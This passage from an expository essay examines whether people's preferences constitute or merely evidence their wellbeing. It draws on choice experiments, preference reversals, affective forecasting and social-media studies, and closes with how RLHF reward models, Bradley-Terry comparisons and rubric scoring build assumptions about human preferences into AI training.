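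If Dorr and colleagues are right, either one career is better for the woman or the two are equally good for her. That would be a bigger problem for the preference satisfaction theory, which derives what is good for her from her preferences, because her preferences don't determine which of these is true.

### Catching people without a preference

Most experiments on choice force people to pick something, which hides any gaps in their preferences. Cettolin and Riedl (2015) avoided this problem in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*. They offered students in Maastricht €15 for drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Urn A held a known mixture that went from all red to all black over 21 decisions, changing by five balls each time. In each decision, a student could choose an urn or declare indifference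 and let a fair random device choose.

Cettolin and Riedl had students choose repeatedly between urn A, whose chance of winning varied, and urn B, or declare indifference. Someone with complete preferences should declare indifference at most once. If she thinks B is exactly as good as a 45% chance of winning, for example, she should prefer A when it offers 50% and B when A offers 40%. Among the 35 students left after excluding those who made plainly bad choices, 48% declared indifference at least twice. When a certain €7.50 replaced urn B, only 10% of another group did so, which suggests that carelessness was not the cause.

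But people who dislike unknown odds might also use the random device as a hedge. The later published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), considers preferences for randomisation alongside incomplete ones, and still finds that about half of the subjects fit a model with incomplete preferences. In *Difficult Decisions* (2025), Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill used a new test and concluded that people randomise because their preferences are incomplete, because they want to hedge, and because they are indifferent.

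In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) gave 639 people 50 comparisons between gambles and let them answer "I don't know". The gambles depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. An algorithm estimated each person's preferences from the answers and used them to choose a gamble on that person's behalf. It ignored any comparison marked "I don't know", so people had a reason to use that answer honestly. About 39% used it at least once, but it made up only about 3% of all answers. People who were sure of the probability of a verb used it nearly as often as people who weren't, so the main cause seems to be unsettled attitudes to risk, which more information wouldn't resolve. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the gambles more complicated and ambiguous, the share of people who answered "I don't know" at least once rose to 76%.

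The same people also made the comparisons without the option of saying "I don't know", and 95% of them contradicted at least one preference they had stated. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign of hidden gaps in people's preferences. Some of it must be carelessness, since one slip in 50 comparisons is enough to put someone in the 95%. The stronger evidence for gaps is that people contradicted themselves most often on the comparisons that others said they couldn't make.

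### Does rationality demand a complete ranking?

Even if people's preferences have gaps, the gaps might be a failure of rationality. The main argument for this is a money pump, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A money pump is a series of choices in which otherwise rational people end up paying for something they could have kept for free, though they knew from the start what choices they would face. For the woman with two careers, it works like this:

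1. She holds an offer of law with $1,000.
2. She can swap it for music. She doesn't prefer what she has, so she may swap.
3. She can then swap music for law without the $1,000. She doesn't prefer music to that either, so she may swap again.

She ends up in the same career and $1,000 poorer. This couldn't happen if her preferences were complete and transitive. She would make the first swap only if she ranked music at least as high as law with $1,000. She would then prefer music to law without the money, so she would refuse the second swap.

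Nothing forces her to swap, which weakens the argument. She could keep her original offer, or stop at music. Gustafsson therefore needs the premise that what she may rationally choose depends only on the options still ahead of her. By the second swap, the $1,000 offer is gone, so having turned it down should make no difference, and she may take law. Her preferences therefore permit her to end up with an offer she considers worse than her original one, and Gustafsson counts that against them.

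The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the premise. In *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post that questions whether advanced AI systems must maximise expected utility, he suggests that someone who has turned down an option should never later choose anything they like less than that option. Under this rule, the woman may swap law plus $1,000 for music, but must then refuse law alone.

This rule doesn't cover every case. Suppose she starts with plain law and can swap it for music, and then swap music for law with $1,000. If she keeps plain law at the start, she hasn't broken the rule, but she misses out on $1,000. Under a stronger rule, she compares whole plans and rejects any plan that is worse than another available plan by all her utility functions. Sami Petersen formally stated a rule like this in 2023 and argued that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from exploitation.

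Gustafsson can object that such rules bind people too tightly to their past. Two women could face the same choice between music and law, yet the rules would allow only the one who never had the $1,000 offer to choose law. But this seems no stranger than Bratman's holidaymaker keeping to the coast because she settled on it in March. The money-pump argument also assumes that the woman choosing a career knows the choices in advance, so it is fair to let her plan for them. The argument does not show that rational people must have complete preferences. Even if it did, she would have to invent a ranking to become rational, and we still couldn't find one by studying her as she is.

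### When the answer depends on the question

Gaps are less troubling than answers that change with the way we ask. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between a safe bet and a long shot, and later to put a price on each. A pair from a later experiment shows the idea:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
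| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | +$3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | +$3.85 |

Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot but demand a higher price for selling the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, so random error doesn't explain the pattern. The usual explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when they set a price but give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose.

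In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect. They listed thirteen possible explanations, including that the students had no money at stake, that they were confused, and that they expected the psychologists running the experiments to deceive them. In their own experiment, Grether and Plott paid some students according to their decisions. When students chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time with no money at stake, and 70% of the time with money at stake. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, and many laboratories have reproduced them since.

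A second line of research suggests that people will base a price on almost any starting number. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, and to say whether they would pay that much for each of six products. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing they might have to buy it. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the lowest numbers offered about $16 on average, and the fifth with the highest offered about $56. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness because people ranked the products sensibly even though their prices were arbitrary.

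This result has held up less well than the preference reversals. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects with ordinary goods and gambles. In 2014, Maniadis and others repeated another of the 2003 experiments, on annoying sounds, and found a much smaller effect than the original. Other studies have found some effect of arbitrary numbers on prices, but it tends to be smaller when people can see that the number is random. The influence of a meaningless number on what people will pay is probably weaker than the original study suggested.

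In a study published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the switch at the time in about 13% of these trials, or about a quarter if we include those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Many of those who didn't notice gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. They later found it in people's choices of jam and tea in a supermarket, and in their answers to questions about morality.

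Choice blindness is evidence that people can explain choices they never made, which makes their stated reasons less trustworthy. It doesn't show that they had no preference, because they may have slightly preferred one face and then missed a switch that nobody expects. But in a follow-up experiment, people who had received the wrong photograph were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again, so believing they had preferred it seems to have helped create a preference for it.

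### Constructed or discovered?

Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. On this view, a man asked what he would pay for a gamble puts together an answer from whatever comes to mind, and the question affects what does. His preferences can therefore shift between two questions asked an hour apart, unlike the changes of heart that people have over a lifetime.

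Constructing a preference doesn't make it arbitrary. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes people as constructing preferences from their reasons and values. A mother who has never thought about two schools may work out that she prefers the smaller one because her son is shy. She would probably reach the same answer next week, because it comes from a concern for him that she already had. Construction becomes a problem when someone's values don't settle the answer and it depends instead on how the question is worded.

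Plott drew a different lesson from his failure to remove the reversals. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people do have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and something at stake to find out what they are. On this view, people's first choices look impulsive and their later ones become more consistent.

The best evidence for this comes from markets. When Grether and the economist James Cox had people trade similar bets in repeated auctions, the usual pattern of reversals largely disappeared after five rounds. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made trades that took money from people who reversed their preferences, and most people stopped reversing after a few losses. At a sports card show, the economist John List gave people one of two souvenirs at random and offered to swap it for the other. If their preferences were stable, about half should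 have accepted, since chance decided which souvenir they got. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors accepted, but nearly half of the professional dealers did.

Practice may make people's choices more consistent even when they learn nothing new about the options. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports some evidence that people who had to choose grew more consistent during the experiment just by thinking about their choices. Most of those who could put off a choice departed from textbook rationality mainly by hesitating, and the choices they did make were fairly consistent. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* cites experiments in which people who had made circular choices were willing to revise them once they noticed.

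But people can become consistent without discovering a preference. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that bids in repeated auctions moved towards the prices of earlier rounds. If a woman bids $6 for a gamble because she has just seen it sell for $6, her valuation comes from the market. Plott's hypothesis is better supported when experience shows people what an option is like than when it shows them what others will pay. It also depends on repetition, and most people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, with years between the choice and the results.

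### Where there is no ranking to satisfy

Preferences look most orderly when people choose among familiar things. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), 138 people chose consumer goods from 50 menus and could pick several items if they liked them equally. Most came close to maximising a utility function. People's rankings also tend to be steadier than the prices they name, as with the keyboards and trackballs. Preferences look least orderly when the options are unfamiliar, complicated or different in kind. Unfortunately for the preference satisfaction theory, many of the choices that affect people's lives most are like this.

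If a man chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot, it is more sensible for the theory to accept that his preferences don't determine which bet is better for him than to count whatever preference he forms when asked. Otherwise he would be better off with the safe bet if we asked him to choose, and with the long shot if we asked him for prices. A salesman could change what is good for him by rewording a question. His preferences still determine much else, since he would presumably prefer either bet to losing $10 however we asked.

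The woman's choice between law and music is a more serious case. If what is good for her depends on how she ranks her options now, neither career is better for her. That may be right, and many people who have faced such a choice would agree. But the range of salaries over which she has no ranking could be wide. If it takes an extra $40,000 a year to make her prefer law, the theory gives no basis for saying that law with an extra $30,000 would be better for her than music, worse, or equally good.

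The summative theory doesn't need her to rank the careers in advance, because it adds up how much she would be drawn to what she gets in each life as she lives it. One total could be higher even though she is torn today. This is an advantage, but it depends on how precise the strength of an attraction is. Suppose her desires determine only that the total for law is between 280 and 340 and the total for music is between 290 and 330. Then neither total is higher, and they aren't equal either.

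Chang thinks that in such cases people can do more than look for an answer. The woman can commit herself to music and so give herself a reason to pursue it that she didn't have before. Preference satisfaction theorists could similarly say that her commitment creates the preference that music then satisfies. But then, before she commits herself, even a friend who knows everything about her can't find out which career she prefers, and a friend who picks one for her has made the decision in her place.

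## Are preferences at least good evidence of wellbeing?

Even if wellbeing is not the satisfaction of preferences, what people prefer may still be good evidence of what is good for them. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, use this idea to defend cost-benefit analysis, in which economists judge a policy partly by what people would pay for it. They concede that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. But they think economists only need preferences to be evidence of what is good for people, which they reliably are when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well.

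This weaker claim avoids most of the counterexamples to the theory. Parfit wanted the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, and the person with an undiscovered cherry allergy was mistaken about the pie. Neither preference was good evidence of what would make the person who held it better off, so the evidential account doesn't imply that either of them benefits from getting what they wanted.

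Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, finds that the account assumes people have true beliefs about their options, are competent judges of what is good for them, and choose for their own benefit. A woman who drinks a glass of water without knowing it contains arsenic has a false belief. If she drinks it knowingly, because nothing else will convince the authorities that they are supplying millions of people with poisoned water, she is not choosing for her own benefit, so her choice is no evidence that the drink is good for her.

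### Checking the evidence without a theory

The philosopher Alexander Sarch replied to Hausman and McPherson that economists need to know how preferences compare with the other evidence of wellbeing they could use, not just that preferences are some evidence of it.

In an experiment published in 2009, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked 33 women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some predictions were based on the man's photograph and personal profile, and others only on how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. Predictions based on the other woman's report had roughly half the average error, though most of the women expected the photograph and profile to be more useful. This was a small study of very short meetings, but it suggests that people's own expectations can be worse evidence of what they will enjoy than the experience of someone who has already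 tried it.

Hersch raises a different problem. Economists who use the evidential account want to remain neutral about what wellbeing is, but they need some idea of what is good for people to tell whether people are competent judges of it. Hausman answers that platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. But where a platitude applies, there is little need to study anyone's choices. Choices are more useful for questions that no platitude settles, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester. On Hersch's reading, economists must therefore extrapolate from cases in which platitudes confirm that people choose well to similar cases in which no platitude applies.

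Even if that is legitimate, Hersch argues, the same reasoning supports other measures. It is also a platitude that people usually know how well their lives are going, which is a reason to ask them how satisfied they are. If their choices and reported satisfaction conflict, someone who is neutral about what wellbeing is has no basis for trusting one more than the other. In 1974, for example, the economist Richard Easterlin reported that income and happiness are much more closely related within a country than between countries or over time. Other economists dispute this. If Easterlin is right, governments that measure wellbeing by income will value economic growth much more highly than those that use reported happiness.

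Hersch concludes that policy-makers must commit themselves to a theory of wellbeing, choose a measure for purely practical reasons, or stop trying to promote wellbeing. That is too pessimistic, because we can sometimes explain a conflict between two measures without a theory of wellbeing. If someone chose a drink because they didn't know it contained arsenic, hedonists and preference satisfaction theorists can agree to disregard the choice. Whether we can resolve a conflict between choice and another measure therefore depends on why the two conflict.

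### Choosing the less happy option

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 but allowed only six. Most people said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. On average, the two answers matched 83% of the time.

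The mismatches were not random. Among the Denver patients, 12% would take the higher salary though they expected to be happier with more sleep, and only 1% did the reverse. The students' answers differed more, especially for choices that resembled the important decisions in their lives:

| Students' choice | Would choose the option they expected to make them less happy | Most common mismatch |
|---|---|---|
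| Apple or orange | 5% | None |
| More sleep or more income | 24% | Chose income (23%) |
| Selective college or more sociable one | 25% | Chose the selective college (22%) |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 38% | Chose the practical career (35%) |

These percentages leave out students who expected the two options to make them equally happy. After happiness, the students' choices were best explained by a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their families' happiness, and social status. Only 7% of the students said that any mismatches in their answers were mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them.

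The survey can't show that anyone would end up worse off, because the choices were hypothetical and the happiness was only predicted. But it is good evidence that people knowingly give up some happiness for other things. A hedonist will think that students who choose the practical career are probably choosing badly. An objective list theorist who values achievement may think they are choosing well, and a preference satisfaction theorist will say that they also cared about things other than happiness. Hersch's objection is strongest here because nothing suggests that the students misunderstood the options, so correcting a factual error won't settle the disagreement.

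### Choosing more pain

In other experiments, people do seem to have made a factual error. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students put one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they put the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water slowly warmed to about 15°C. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but less so for most of them. When asked which trial they would like to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

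The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, but on average the students remembered it as less uncomfortable overall and even as less cold at its coldest. The effect depended on the milder ending. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell clearly in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people judge an unpleasant experience mainly by its worst and final moments and give little weight to how long it lasted.

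They called the choice a mistake because no student mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. They also doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. This argument assumes only that more pain is worse if nothing makes up for it, which is the kind of platitude about wellbeing that Hausman has in mind.

The experiment was small, and the extra pain was mild and brief. But the researchers repeated it without asking people to rate their discomfort during the trials, and 24 of 37 chose the longer trial. A 2022 meta-analysis by Balca Alaybek and colleagues found that the worst and final moments of an experience strongly predict how people later judge it, while its length makes almost no difference. The average of all the moments predicts those judgements about as well, so memory isn't as poor a guide as the cold-water experiment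 might suggest.

A preference for the longer experience can also be good for people. In a trial with 682 patients, published in 2003, Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman had doctors leave the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes at the end of some colonoscopies, which made the last part less painful. The patients who got the extra minutes remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were somewhat more likely to return for another. Since a later colonoscopy might detect cancer early, a few more minutes of mild discomfort may have been worth it. The students in the cold-water experiment got no such benefit.

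### Predicting feelings

The students at the water tub misjudged an experience they had just had. Most choices also require people to predict how they will feel, which psychologists call affective forecasting. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked young academics how happy they would be in the years after getting a permanent post or failing to get one. The young academics expected a large difference, but academics who had failed to get a post in the previous five years were about as happy as those who had succeeded.

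The people in that comparison might have differed in other ways. A 2003 study by Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert avoided this problem because a university had assigned its students to halls of residence by lottery. The students expected to be much happier in the desirable halls than in the undesirable ones. A year later, their hall made hardly any difference to their happiness.

In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that some findings of this kind result from how researchers word their questions. People may think they are predicting how they will feel about an event, such as losing an election, but researchers later ask how they feel in general. Levine's team found that forecasts were much more accurate when the two questions matched. Wilson and Gilbert replied that people still overestimate their feelings in studies without this flaw. Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed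 earlier experiments and found that people who expected to feel worse than others usually did, even if they were wrong about how bad they would feel.

People who exaggerate a difference may still get the order right. A student who expects to be far happier in the better hall, but is only slightly happier there, has ranked the two halls correctly. The exaggeration matters when she has to give something up. If she works late shifts to pay an extra $3,000 a year for the better hall, her willingness to pay is poor evidence that it is worth that much to her. This is a particular problem for cost-benefit analysis, which relies on the strength of people's preferences as well as their order.

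### Wanting without liking

People can also feel driven towards something they correctly predict they won't enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that wanting and liking depend on partly separate systems in the brain. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, which gives researchers a sign of liking that doesn't depend on what the animal chooses. Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine-producing cells in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved with food in front of them, but they licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sugar in their mouths.

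Researchers have also produced wanting without any apparent liking. Mice with unusually high levels of dopamine work harder for sweets but show no more sign of enjoying them. In 2020 Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge reported that many rats kept returning to touch an electrified rod, despite the shocks, when part of their amygdala was stimulated each time they approached it.

These findings fit the reports of some people with addictions, who crave a drug they no longer enjoy. But the most direct evidence comes from rodents, and a rat's facial expressions are an uncertain guide to what it feels. Berridge's "wanting" is also much narrower than a preference. It is an urge that the smell of a cigarette or the buzz of a phone can trigger, and a smoker may feel it while ranking not smoking higher overall. So the research counts against treating every choice as evidence of wellbeing more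 than it counts against trusting people's considered preferences. A hedonist would see this as a reason to measure pleasure directly. But even someone who rejects hedonism can accept that a smoker's lighting up is very weak evidence that smoking is good for him if a cue would have made him do it either way.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

People use social media many times a day, so if their choices about it turn out to be bad for them, inexperience can't explain much of that. In a study published in 2020, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group of those who would accept less than $102 to deactivate. Leaving Facebook gave this group about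 an hour a day for other things, though they knew less about the news. An index of their subjective wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments from before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only the first week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041. Both effects are in the same direction as the earlier result but even smaller. Both studies measured what happens when some people leave while most of their friends stay.

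It may be rational to demand $100 for giving up something that makes you slightly less happy. Some users may have wanted to follow the election or keep up with distant relatives, and thought this was worth a small loss of happiness, much like the students who would choose the practical career. The experiments show that choice and reported happiness can diverge in real life as well as in surveys, but they don't show which is the better evidence of wellbeing.

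In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) compared people's choices with their own plans. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and gave some of them an app for setting daily time limits that they couldn't easily override the same day. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end of the study. Over 12 weeks, the limits reduced the time people spent on social media, web browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

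A second treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes less per day, which suggests that part of the use was habit. Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that use would fall by 31% if people had no self-control problems. This figure depends on the model's assumptions about how habits form and fade. The participants had also chosen to join the study, which took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the researchers' surveys encouraged them to set limits that matched their ideal use.

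People's plans are not always a better guide to what is good for them than what they do at the time. A man who works too much might set himself a strict limit on evenings with friends, and be better off breaking it. *Digital Addiction*, however, provides other evidence that the plans were the better guide. Both treatments brought people's actual use closer to what they considered ideal, and people reported losing less sleep to their phones and procrastinating less. Even so, the estimate implies that more than two-thirds of the use was not due to self-control problems.

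### Products that people wish did not exist

Even when someone has excellent self-control and understands the options perfectly, their choice can mislead us about their wellbeing. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied what college students would pay to use TikTok and Instagram, and what they would pay for everyone to stop. More than 1,000 American students took part, according to *Product market traps in social media* (2026), their later summary of the experiment. TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to go without it for four weeks while other students kept it. But they would have paid an average of $24 for everyone on their campus, themselves included, to lose access for the same period.

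If we give the existing situation a value of zero, the average user's preferences look like this:

| Situation on campus for four weeks | Value to the average TikTok user |
|---|---|
| Everyone who uses TikTok keeps it | $0 |
| Only this student gives it up | −$55 |
| Everyone gives it up | +$24 |

An economist who observed only the students' individual choices would conclude that TikTok is worth $55 to each of them. Yet on average they would rather it weren't available on their campus. The most common reason they gave for using it anyway was fear of missing out. As long as everyone else is on TikTok, a student who stays is choosing the better of her two options. We can't infer from her choice that she is better off because TikTok exists.

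This result is consistent with the preference satisfaction theory. If we count the students' preferences over all three situations, the theory correctly implies that they would be better off in the last one, assuming they are right about what it would be like. The result counts only against inferring people's preferences from their choices among the options they happen to have. It is also limited to college students, a four-week period and one campus at a time, so it doesn't show what students would pay to abolish TikTok everywhere. And because it measures what they would pay and not how their lives would go, it doesn't show whether they would in fact be better off.

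### When is choice good evidence?

A person's choice is strong evidence that something is good for them if they would have been much less likely to choose it if it were not good for them. Suppose a woman chooses between two dishes at lunch, and nine times out of ten she picks the one that is better for her. If we start with no idea which is better and she picks the soup, the odds are 9 to 1 that the soup is better for her.

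Suppose she also opens a video app on 80% of the evenings when it would do her good and on 70% of the evenings when it wouldn't. If the odds that it will do her good start out even, seeing her open it raises them only to 8 to 7. The evidence is weak even though she opens the app most evenings, and the same can be true of the clicks that ranking algorithms learn from.

When someone chooses between two lunch dishes at a canteen, her choice is good evidence of what is good for her because she has tried both before and soon finds out whether she enjoyed the one she picked. She is also choosing for herself, and would probably have made the same choice the day before. Choice is weaker evidence when these conditions don't hold. If she picks the dish her children like, her choice is better evidence of what is good for them. If the smell of frying changes her mind at the counter, what she planned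 to order may be the better guide. Her choice is also evidence only about the dishes on offer. She may prefer the soup to the salad and still wish the canteen would close so that her colleagues would go out for lunch together.

We can often get better evidence of what is good for someone by asking her the day before she chooses, asking people who have already tried the options, or asking her about options that nobody has offered her. These methods are least conclusive for the largest decisions. She gets little practice at choosing a career, and theories of wellbeing disagree about what would count as choosing well. If she takes a practical career over one she would enjoy more, her reasons are better evidence of whether it is good for her than the choice itself.

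## What do systems that learn preferences assume about people?

The designers of a program that learns preferences from people's choices have to assume some connection between what people do and what they prefer. If a woman opens a video app on an evening when it does her no good, a friend who knows her can discount the choice, but a program that learns from millions of such choices needs a general rule for interpreting them. The designers write their assumption as an equation, which makes it easier to examine than most assumptions about human nature.

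### Working back from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where rewards are numbers that its designers assign to what happens. Designers can easily reward a chess program for winning, but nobody can list the right number for every way of cleaning a kitchen. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in a 2000 paper, the system instead watches a person and estimates which rewards would explain that person's behaviour.

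People make mistakes, so researchers usually assume that choices follow preferences only roughly. In the most common model, the probability that someone chooses an option *c* is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility, exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by the total for all the options makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. Suppose soup has a utility of 2 for a diner and salad a utility of 1. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If β is 1, she takes the soup 73% of the time, and if β is 5, more than 99% of the time. An observer can't tell from her choices alone whether she has a high β or a strong preference, because a β of 1 and a utility gap of 5 would produce the same behaviour as a β of 5 and a gap of 1.

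The model treats errors as random, and worse errors as rarer. But many human errors are systematic. If the woman opens the video app from habit, the model will treat each evening as evidence that she values it, and more data will only make the estimate more certain. The model also implies that adding an option never changes the relative odds of choosing the others. If a diner is equally likely to take soup or salad, and the canteen adds a second soup that she can't tell from the first, the model absurdly predicts that her chance of having salad will fall from a half to a third.

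### Learning from comparisons

With only two options, and β set to 1, the same model gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the options' scores. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win a game. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. With about an hour of this feedback, the researchers could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write down a reward by hand.

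Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, with the help of about 40 contractors. This is the best-known early example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for general-purpose language models. It had three steps:

1. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate model answers that the contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts.
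2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers. The researchers split these rankings into pairs and trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicted which one the contractors preferred.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to produce answers with higher scores.

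In the second step, the reward model incurs a penalty of −ln P for each pair, where P is the probability it gave to the contractor's actual choice. If P was 75%, the penalty is 0.29, and if P was 25%, it is 1.39. Training changes the scores to make the average penalty as small as possible. In the third step, the language model maximises

score − λ × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability)

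where the old probability comes from the model trained in the first step. The second term discourages the model from drifting into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. If λ is 0.5, making an answer twenty times as likely as before costs about 1.5 points.

The contractors preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they even preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mainly their contractors and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

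### What a 75 per cent vote hides

The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so split votes were common. Suppose that 75 out of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. To match this, the gap between the scores, *d*, must satisfy

1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = 0.75

so exp(−d) = 1/3, and d = ln 3, or about 1.10. At least three quite different situations could produce this vote:

- All the raters mildly prefer A, but a quarter of them pick B by mistake.
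- Seventy-five raters strongly prefer A, and twenty-five strongly prefer B.
- Every rater is torn, like the woman choosing between law and music, but has to pick one, and most pick A because it comes first on the screen.

In the first situation, everyone should get A. In the second, it would be better to find out which kind of user is asking. In the third, the raters have given no reason to favour either answer. The reward model learns the same gap of 1.10 in all three.

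The second situation is common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one set of comparisons and 24% in another. Only a minority of the disagreements involved mistakes or faulty answers. Length was a more frequent cause, as when raters disagreed over a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

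Splitting rankings into pairs also loses information. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then gets a 50–50 vote. The votes are the same if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But B is nobody's favourite in the first group and the favourite of half the raters in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, cites a proof that comparisons of two answers can't identify the different types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

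A vote also gives little information about how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model gives these two improvements the same importance. They prove that no training method using only such comparisons can always find the language model that its developer would most prefer, because the comparisons don't show how to trade an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another. They asked five raters how much they would pay for the better answer, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. The test favours the first model, which was trained on the same kind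 of judgement, but the result suggests that plain choices leave out much of what people can report about the strength of their preferences.

Christiano and colleagues let raters say they couldn't compare two clips, but left those answers out of the data. Many later datasets don't offer the option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that forcing people to answer can make a rational person look irrational. If the woman choosing between careers picks law one day and music the next, the noisy-choice model will count the switch as an error, even though she has no ranking of the two careers.

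### Rubrics and checkable answers

Newer methods include direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this method still combines different raters' preferences without any theory of whose preferences should count.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two further sources of reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can check whether an answer is correct, so nobody has to prefer it. Developers must still decide how much to reward other qualities, such as style or brevity. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model applies to each answer. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the score is a weighted average:

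score = total weight of the criteria the answer meets / total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine gives 5 points for stating the right dose, 3 for mentioning side effects and 2 for plain language. An answer that only gives the right dose scores 5/10. An answer in plain language that covers the side effects but gets the dose wrong also scores 5/10. Making the trade-off visible is an improvement, but the rubric still puts everything on one scale.

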